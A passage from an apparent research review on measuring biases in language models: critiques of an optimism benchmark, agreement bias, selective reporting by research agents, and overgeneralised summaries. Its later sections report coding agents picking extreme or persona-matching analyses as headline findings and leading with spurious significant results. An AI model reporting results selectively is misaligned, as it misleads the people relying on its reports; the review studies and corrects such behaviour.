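The most direct attempt to measure a lean this way comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, household tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. A model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student does not pass, each from 0 to 100. The score, which they call Skew, is

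Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. All 16 models they tested had average scores clearly different from zero. Fourteen were positive, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two negative scores were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

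The scores barely changed with the randomness setting, or when the scenario was about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied far more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points). This suggests that Skew measures a real property of a model, though that property is not optimism.

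### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Swapping the two estimates leaves the result unchanged, so a model that expects success can get the same score as one that expects failure.

The paper opens with a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70 percent and its chance of failure at 15 percent. These answers score 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as "pessimistic" even though the model rates success almost five times as likely as failure. A model that gave success 15 percent and failure 70 percent would also score −15. Cho and Koshiyama call a real pair of answers from GPT-5.4 pessimistic because it scores −8, although the model gave the exam student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of not passing.

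A little algebra shows what is going on. Suppose the evidence supports a success chance of p. A model may add a points to whatever outcome the question names. It may also have an optimistic tilt, which adds v points to success and takes v points off failure:

P(success) = p + a + v

P(failure) = (100 − p) + a − v

The score is then 2a, because the optimism cancels out. A model that added 20 points to every estimate of success and subtracted 20 from every estimate of failure would score zero. Optimism does affect the difference between the two estimates, which is 2(p + v) − 100, but it can't be separated from p there because p is unknown.

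A real tilt might be less symmetrical. A model that raised only its success estimates by 10 points would score +10 and be correctly labeled "optimistic", but it would also score +10 if it instead raised only its failure estimates by 10 points.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to moral questions but interprets the result in the opposite way. Huang expresses the answers to two opposite questions in terms of the same outcome, then subtracts one from the other. Huang treats the difference as the effect of the question's form, and the model's actual view as what remains when that effect cancels out. Skew is the same kind of difference, because P(success) and 100 − P(failure) are both estimates of success.

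Cho and Koshiyama do go some way toward meeting this objection. They split the score into two components, which are the distances of the average success estimate and the average failure estimate from 50. If success is above 50 and failure below it, they call the pattern classical optimism, and the reverse is pessimism. If both are above 50, the model is overclaiming, and if both are below, it is underclaiming. They give the components for six models, from a smaller run of the test:

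| Model | Average success estimate | Average failure estimate | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

None of the six fits the paper's own definition of classical optimism. The main results list Haiku and Gemini Pro as optimistic, but both fit the paper's definition of pessimism. Their failure estimates also exceed their success estimates by more than Sonnet's do, although the paper labels Sonnet pessimistic. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both estimates, not from optimism, but its headline count still includes that model among the 14 optimists.

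The components don't justify the labels either, because 50 is an arbitrary reference point. If only 40 percent of such exams, shops and exercise routines turned out well, a perfectly accurate model would answer 40 to the success question and 60 to the failure question, and would look pessimistic. The failure question is also just the success question with a "not" added, so any effect of the word "not" can't be separated from the effect of a bad outcome.

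Skew equals the sum of the signed errors on the two questions, whatever the true probability is. GLM-4.7-flash's skew of +16.6 therefore means that its estimates were too high overall, by about 8 points each on average. If a model overestimates the probability of whatever the question names, a user who asks "How likely is it that this is dangerous?" will get an answer that is too high, which can cause a false alarm, and a user who asks "How likely is it that this is safe?" will be wrongly reassured.

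Newer models may have less of this problem. In Potash's tests, probabilities that should have added up to 100 percent typically totaled within 2 points of it for every model. Those scenarios contained more evidence than OptimismBench's do, so newer models might still do worse on vaguer questions.

### Training, added sentences and warnings

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 items that stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as an admission rate of 25 percent. Every model gave the correct figure and scored zero for distortion. This shows that the models can handle complementary probabilities, and that the distortion appears when they have to form their own estimate. It doesn't show whether the distortion is optimism, since copying a number leaves no room for any tendency.

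They also compared 11 base models with the assistants developers made from them. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The score rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the one Mistral pair. The Mistral result means little because the base model gave a usable answer only 11 percent of the time. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time.

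The changes are large, so post-training affects how the two estimates add up. Gemma-2-2b's total rose from 82.5 to 136, an average of 68 each for an outcome and its opposite. The model seems to have learned to assign high probabilities to everything. It is unknown whether post-training made any of these models' estimates more hopeful.

Another experiment added one sentence to each scenario. For example, a startup might have "retained several customers for multiple contract cycles", or its expenses might be rising almost as fast as its revenue. A favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. GPT-5.4's score stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative throughout. The paper treats the shift as susceptibility to narrative, but loyal customers are evidence that a business will survive, and a good forecaster should respond to them. The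 larger effect of favourable sentences could be a sign of optimism, or those sentences may have been stronger evidence.

Finally, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compared this 3.5-point drop with a score of +10.0 and concluded that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. If the average covers both questions, the warning removed twice that much, because the sum of the two estimates fell by 7 points. It would also have been the wrong kind of correction, because a model correcting for optimism should lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates, leaving the average about the same.

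The formula works worst outside probability. The significance of a venture's opportunities and risks, for example, need not add up to 100, since a venture can have plenty of both. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the formula to ratings of significance and of how strongly a model recommends acting and not acting. The scores were positive for significance in all seven models and negative for recommendations in six, and they conclude that models are optimistic when they weigh factors and cautious when they recommend. But Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 on recommendations means that its ratings for acting and not acting added up to about 30, so it recommended neither strongly.

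### Agreement bias

Survey researchers have long studied the tendency to favour whatever the question names. People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call *acquiescence bias*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10 percent, and tests five models, including GPT-4o, for the same bias. The models answered questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?"

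The published counts don't support Braun's conclusion that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model chose the second option in an either-or version of the question. But "no" to a "disagree" question means the first option, so Braun should have compared those answers with first-option choices.

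A simpler check is to count the "yes" answers across both forms of the question. A consistent model answers "yes" to one form and "no" to the other, so half of its answers should be "yes". In Braun's English data, four of the five models leaned toward "yes" on this pair of questions, giving that answer 60 to 65 percent of the time, while GPT-4o gave it 49 percent of the time. All five leaned toward "yes" in Polish, and the German results were mixed.

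Other work has found that models lean toward answering "no". Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models of the GPT-4o generation judge 213 news headlines while playing the part of survey respondents. On a six-point scale, the models rated 40 percent of the headlines as positive. They said yes to only 23 percent when asked "Is this headline positive?" and no to 59 percent when asked "Is this headline negative?" The same headlines therefore seemed mostly negative or mostly positive depending on which yes-or-no question the models were asked.

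Lu and colleagues also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters K and L, and swapped the letters' meanings in half the trials. The models still called only 25 percent of the headlines positive, fewer than the human ratings implied. This is modest evidence of a lean toward bad news that doesn't depend on the word "no". The lean appeared only when the models had to choose between two answers. Their ratings on the six-point scale showed no consistent lean. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes the tendency to answer "no" more to the format of the answer than to its content.

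Average accuracy can hide a lean toward one kind of answer. The baseline score in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) is therefore the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no", so a model that always says "yes" gets zero.

Huang's study is the most thorough and covers newer models. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. The trials varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B. These variations separate three preferences that a single yes-or-no question mixes together: for a particular word, for an answer's position, and for the affirmative verdict whatever its label.

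On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the answer printed last. It had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42. A pull toward the word "no" had probably offset this preference on the yes-or-no questions. More reasoning reduced the preference to +0.22.

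Agreement bias therefore exists in some but not all recent models, and a test that only balances "yes" and "no" can miss it. Huang found that these effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so a set of easy questions could make a susceptible model look robust.

### Swapping which outcome is alarming

A test for a lean toward alarm must vary only how alarming the outcome is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares a model's estimates of how likely an event is to happen to an abstract subject and to the model itself. Those estimates can differ for good reasons, because some events, such as catching a cold, can't happen to a language model.

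This design is a proposal, though published studies have used parts of it. In the scenario, a river sample contains either K or M, two compounds that are equally common in the river. Of a dozen readings from the sample, some are closer to what K would produce and others to what M would. In one version, K is a poison and M is a harmless plant pigment; the other version swaps them. The readings are the same in both versions, so the probability that the sample contains K should also be the same.

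The model estimates the chance of K and of M in each version, with a separate conversation for each of the four estimates. The *danger shift* is how many percentage points the estimate for a compound rises when that compound becomes the poison, averaged over K and M. The table gives invented answers for four invented models, with evidence that supports a 60 percent chance of K.

| Invented model | K, if K is the poison | M, if K is the poison | K, if M is the poison | M, if M is the poison | Sum minus 100, in either version | Danger shift |
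|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates whatever the question names | 65 | 45 | 65 | 45 | +10 | 0 |
| Leans toward danger | 64 | 36 | 56 | 44 | 0 | +8 |
| Does both | 69 | 41 | 61 | 49 | +10 | +8 |
| Underrates whatever the question names and leans away from danger | 51 | 39 | 59 | 31 | −10 | −8 |

The danger shift classifies the third and fourth models correctly. OptimismBench's formula would classify the third as optimistic, although that model rates each compound as more likely when it is poisonous, and the fourth as pessimistic, although that model understates danger.

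Half of the questions should ask for the chance that the sample does *not* contain the compound, and those answers should be subtracted from 100. The order in which the scenario describes the compounds should also vary. With two versions, two compounds, two wordings and two orders, each scenario needs 16 prompts. Rephrasing some of them, as Potash did, would separate lasting inconsistency from inconsistency that depends on the phrasing. In Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but much more of Gemini's inconsistency persisted when the wording changed.

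Each scenario counts as one observation in the statistics. If 60 scenarios gave an average danger shift of 8 points with a standard deviation of 20 (also invented numbers), the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 3 to 13 points.

Three details could spoil the test:

- **Base rates.** Poisons are rarer than pigments in most rivers, so without the statement that both are equally common, a lower estimate for the poison would be reasonable. Research on people has the same difficulty. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) describes work by Weber and Hilton in which the severity of an event affected how probable people took it to be, but so did how common they thought such events were.
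- **Too much precision.** The readings should be in words. If the scenario gives every probability, a good model will calculate the answer, and no lean will show.
- **Asking for a decision.** The question must be about probability and not about whether to close the river to swimmers. Closing it can be sensible even at a 30 percent chance of poison, so that decision wouldn't show whether the model had overrated the danger.

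The swap works better for measuring a lean toward alarming conclusions than a lean toward novel ones. Testing for novelty would mean keeping the data fixed and swapping which of two explanations is the established one. An established explanation usually has more evidence behind it, so a model would be right to prefer it.

The closest published experiment is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed with the wording in 32 percent of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and flipped between yes and no in fewer than 1 percent. The models also rated the risk 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale when the wording stressed failure, and human raters who read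 a sample of the answers saw a similar difference.

So the wording of a risk affects how alarming the answer is. The experiment doesn't show a lean toward alarm, because the favourable wording may have made the answers too reassuring. It also never swaps which outcome is harmful, and the failure wording is again the one with "not" in it.

### Consistent and wrong

None of these tests can show that a model is accurate. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails. These estimates are consistent because they add up to 1, but both are wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that always answering 50 percent is also consistent.

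Paleka and colleagues also measured how well consistency predicts accuracy in forecasters built on models from 2024. One check was whether a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100 percent. On questions from forecasting sites, the forecasters that were more consistent on this check were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.60), but on questions generated from news articles the correlation was weakly negative (−0.36). Two checks that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy better on both sets (0.71 to 0.92). One of them tests whether the chance of one event, times the chance of a second event given the first, equals the chance of both. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate.

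The danger shift has the same limit. Suppose a model puts the chance of K at 64 percent when K is the poison and 56 percent when it is the pigment. The model leans toward danger in the sense that danger raises its estimate. But if the readings really support 64 percent, the estimate for the poison is correct and the one for the pigment is too low. We need cases with known answers, where we can calculate signed errors, to tell which estimate is wrong.

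## Which errors come to light

Most people learn about a model's mistakes from things like screenshots, news stories and colleagues' complaints. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 dramatic and 50 dull, and people notice 60 percent of the dramatic ones and 10 percent of the dull ones. They then know of 30 dramatic errors and 5 dull ones, so the model seems to lean toward drama by six to one. A sign test on those 35 errors would make the lean look almost certain, because the test assumes people were equally likely to find either kind.

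The ratio of dramatic to dull errors that people see is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two noticing rates, here 1 × 6. If the model had instead made 20 dramatic errors and 80 dull ones, people would know of 12 dramatic and 8 dull, so the model would seem to lean slightly toward drama despite leaning strongly away from it.

### Where the filtering happens

An agent that analyses data may try dozens of approaches and write up only one. A software pipeline may generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. Users share the answers that surprised them, and journalists cover the failures that make a good story. If a dramatic error were twice as likely as a dull one to get through each of these four steps, it would be 16 times as likely to reach a newspaper.

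Public incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, depend on a similar chain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes it as a funnel in which the biases at each stage multiply. Acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English-speaking victims are the most likely to be recorded. The databases would probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, because the harm is too diffuse for anyone to sue over or write about.

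Researchers who work with these databases describe the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists reliance on media coverage among its main limitations. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, and one such volunteer described stopping when new articles offered nothing new or interesting. Nobody can infer the true mix of cases from the mix in a database without knowing how often each kind of harm is noticed. Chat logs that people publish because a conversation went badly have the same weakness.

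Filtering inside automated systems is easier to study, because researchers can run the systems themselves. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that run experiments and write papers. Both programs chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for a final check. They favoured experiments that did well on that data even when the earlier results were weak. The paper found no evidence that the programs deliberately picked metrics that made their results look better, and the programs tended to avoid benchmarks on which their methods happened to do well.

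### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy scores is on average too high, even when each score is unbiased. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Suppose an agent tests 16 rewordings of a prompt, none of which makes any real difference, and each measured improvement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 16 measurements will average about zero, but the best will show an average improvement of 1.77 × 5 = 8.9 points, because the agent has picked the one with the luckiest error. With only 4 rewordings, it would be 1.03 × 5 = 5.2 points. (The multipliers are the average maximum of 16 and of 4 random draws from a standard bell curve.)

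Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better. When the loop used 16 questions to compare versions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The curse also affects public rankings of models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the two models tied for first place, at 79.2 percent, scored 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 new records set on this test in 2025, 7 beat the previous record by less than that. Their method repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, ranks the models again and measures how far each winner's score exceeds that model's score on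 the full test. To check the method, they picked leaders on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The direction of the error depends on which estimate an agent chooses to report. Even if its individual estimates are unbiased, an agent will exaggerate the danger on average if it reports the most alarming one, and understate it if it reports the most reassuring. The remedy is to measure the chosen result again on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

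Significance tests have the same problem. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false positive one time in 20. An agent that runs 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false positive.

### Coding agents that choose what to report

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how a stated belief affects an agent's choice of result. They gave 20 agents a pro-immigration persona and 20 an anti-immigration one, and asked them all whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one as its headline finding. The two groups' average estimates of how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points. This was 72 percent of the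 gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers scrambled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose their headlines. Reviewers saw little wrong with the individual analyses. Across all four of the study's questions, 86 percent of the 160 headline analyses passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts rated a sample of 40, and most of them passed 31.

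Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a result with the other analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Their *m-value* is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. For the immigration question, they pooled 4,392 analyses that had passed review. If 100 of these were at least as negative as a reported result, its m-value would be 2 × 100 ÷ 4,392, or about 0.046. Of 897 analyses reported by the human teams, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if the teams had drawn analyses at random from the pool. Of the statistically significant analyses, 40 percent had an m-value below 0.05.

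This suggests that people selectively report extreme results. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which could also make those analyses look unusual. An unusual analysis may also be the best one, and the m-value depends on which agents are in the pool.

The study doesn't show a lean toward dramatic conclusions. On the question of whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, agents told to believe that it does reported larger effects than agents told to be sceptical. The agents' selections matched the belief they were assigned, whether or not that belief was alarming.

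Newer models may not respond to personas this way. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reproduced the immigration result with Sonnet 4.6, but no agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its persona.

A request for a "compelling, defensible finding" had a much larger effect. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary job-support programme with 2,000 participants and set every effect of the programme to zero. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5 percent of the time.

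| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Share of those whose opening said the finding did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% |

All four agents selected heavily, but the Claude models usually warned the reader at once. Their errors could only go upward, as in a test made entirely of harmless cases. The wording of the request probably matters too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that telling two agents to look for a confirming result barely changed their estimates but did change one agent's verdicts.

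Gunsilius and colleagues also devised a correction for the p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. It works as follows:

1. Save the agent's final analysis as a program, and run it on many random subsamples of the data.
2. Separate the *favourable* subsamples, where the program gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, from the rest.
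3. Restart the agent with its original prompt on subsamples of both kinds, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. Calculate the corrected value:

corrected p = (p × a₁) ÷ [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

Here a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and a₀ is the share for the rest. If the two are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on how good the result looked, and p stays the same.

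The team tried this on survey data from a famous 1994 study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage. GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with p = 0.025. It repeated its choice on 12.6 percent of the favourable subsamples and 7.2 percent of the others, so the corrected p is 0.043, with an upper confidence limit of 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its choice about 90 percent of the time on both kinds of subsample, so its p-value needed no correction. It had usually declined to follow the instruction in the prompt to lead with the most statistically compelling result.

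In the trials with no real effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. But when the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect only about 50 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a test chosen in advance. Each correction took hundreds of reruns, and in 19 of the 99 usable trials without effects, the agent never chose the same analysis again, so there was no estimate.

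Agents often try to correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran, but do so inconsistently. On different subsamples of the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. In the simulated trials, each agent gave the corrected p-value in the opening of at most a quarter of its reports of significant results.

### Errors that nobody looks for

People may also undercount dull errors because finding them takes extra work. A false alarm gives people something to check, but they have less reason to keep looking when a model reports finding nothing. The balanced model from the start of this report had 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 100 cases. An overseer who investigated all of its alarms and none of its all-clears would find 10 false alarms and no misses. To the same overseer, a model with 2 false alarms and 18 misses would also seem to err only toward alarm.

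Some misses, however, are hard to overlook. If a model passes a faulty bridge as safe and the bridge collapses, people will hear about the error, but if it wrongly condemns a sound bridge and the city demolishes it, nobody may ever find out. A record of bridge accidents would contain the misses and none of the false alarms, so the model would seem to lean toward reassurance. Whether people notice an error depends on its consequences as well as on how dramatic the conclusion was, so it's hard to guess which way a collection of known errors is skewed.

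### Auditing a random sample

Dividing each count in the opening example by its noticing rate corrects it, giving 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 dramatic errors and 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 dull ones. People rarely know these rates, but an auditor who chooses outputs at random does, because the auditor decides what share of the outputs to check.

The auditor has to sample from everything the model produced and check reports of "nothing found" as carefully as reports of a problem. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit data from the organisations that use a system, because public incident databases don't supply the denominators needed to calculate rates. For research agents, the auditor also needs the analyses that the agent ran but didn't report. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-written research, it was right 51 percent of the time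 when it had only the paper and 74 percent when it had the logs and code.

An auditor may want to check a larger share of the striking outputs, since mistakes there can do serious harm. This is fine as long as the auditor weights the results afterwards. Suppose the model in the opening example produced 200 striking outputs, including the 50 dramatic errors, and 800 plain ones, including the 50 dull errors. The auditor checks half of the striking outputs and a fifth of the plain ones.

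| | Striking outputs | Plain outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Checked, chosen at random | 100 | 160 |
| Errors found, on average | 25 | 10 |
| Weight (total ÷ checked) | 2 | 5 |
| Estimated errors | 50 | 50 |

In the raw counts, dramatic errors outnumber dull ones by 2.5 to 1, but the weighted counts show no lean toward drama. The estimates are still rough, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 38 to 62 for dramatic errors and 23 to 77 for dull ones, so a second audit should check more plain outputs.

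Gunsilius and colleagues' formula uses the same kind of weighting. If there were no real effect, only about 2.5 percent of datasets would look as favourable as the restaurant data did to GPT-6-Luna, but the team used favourable subsamples for 38 percent of its reruns to get enough of them. The formula restores the true proportions by multiplying a₁ by p and a₀ by 1 − p.

An audit can also reveal the noticing rates. In the example, users would already have reported about 15 of the 25 dramatic errors the auditor found and 1 of the 10 dull ones, which matches the original rates of 60 and 10 percent. The overseer could then use these rates to correct later complaint counts, if users' habits don't change. But if the auditor skips the "nothing found" outputs altogether, no weighting can recover the number of misses.

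## Summaries and rewrites of scientific findings

Exaggeration and understatement are easier to measure in summaries and rewrites than in forecasts, because the model's text can be compared with its source. If a source says a drug "may help some patients" and the model writes that it "helps patients", the model has overstated the source, whether or not the drug works. Researchers have measured changes in how broadly a claim applies and in how certain it sounds.

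The source may already be exaggerated. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. The claim was generally stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussion sections, except in the social sciences and humanities.

### Broader than the source

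Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones have since replaced them all. A conclusion counted as broad if it had any of three features:

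- It was generic, meaning that it described a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75 percent", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

In one case, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Two people coded the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing which were summaries. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

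Summaries from six of the ten models contained broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3's summaries as for the abstracts, though odds make the difference sound larger than percentages do. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes in each direction. Only the 80 narrow medical abstracts could become broader and only the 20 broad ones could become narrower, so the two rates need separate denominators. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for a summary:

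| Model | Narrow abstracts made broad (of 80) | Broad abstracts made narrow (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly tended to broaden abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened almost five times as many abstracts as it narrowed, but its rates of broadening and narrowing are nearly equal, so the mix of broad and narrow abstracts could explain the whole difference. Twenty broad abstracts are too few to estimate the rates in the last column precisely.

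The paper reports that the three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and it suggests using Claude for summaries. The evidence is strongest for Claude 2, which broadened 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13. It is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries of the medical abstracts had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts. Its estimated effect was almost as large as ChatGPT-4.5's, which the paper lists among the six models that overgeneralised. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter limit of 0.025 in the paper's methods section.

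The count also depends heavily on tense. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, so a summary can count as broader just because "was" became "is". For each of the four older models, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense under every prompt. For example, an abstract's statement that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer became "is associated" in the summary.

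The models showed no overall tendency to add advice, the kind of broadening closest to sounding an alarm. With the simple prompt, the four older models added a recommendation 19 times and removed one 30 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. With this prompt, DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 80 narrow abstracts, up from 29, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened only 8, down from 14. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to how people think of something more after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation.

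They also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full clinical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. This is a demanding comparison, because university press officers have more reason to promote the research and might have drawn broad conclusions more often than the experts did.

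### More certain than the source

Belem and colleagues used the model judge described earlier, which they had checked against 129 people, to study certainty. Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as a sentence for the *New York Times*. The models also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, either as a paraphrase or in simpler language.

The share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original ranged from 12.5 percent, when GPT-5.4-nano simplified X-ray reports, to 75.3 percent, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote news. Most of the changes were slight. If we count only rewrites that were "clearly" more or less certain, the share for news falls to between 4 and 16 percent, depending on the model.

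On the scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, four models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

Larger models from three of the families didn't all follow this pattern. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in each direction.

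| Model | News, raised | News, lowered | X-ray paraphrase, raised | X-ray paraphrase, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

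GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when writing news, but raised it almost six times as often as it lowered it when paraphrasing X-ray reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the opposite way on both tasks. Because each model's lean changed direction with the task, a single figure for either model would be misleading.

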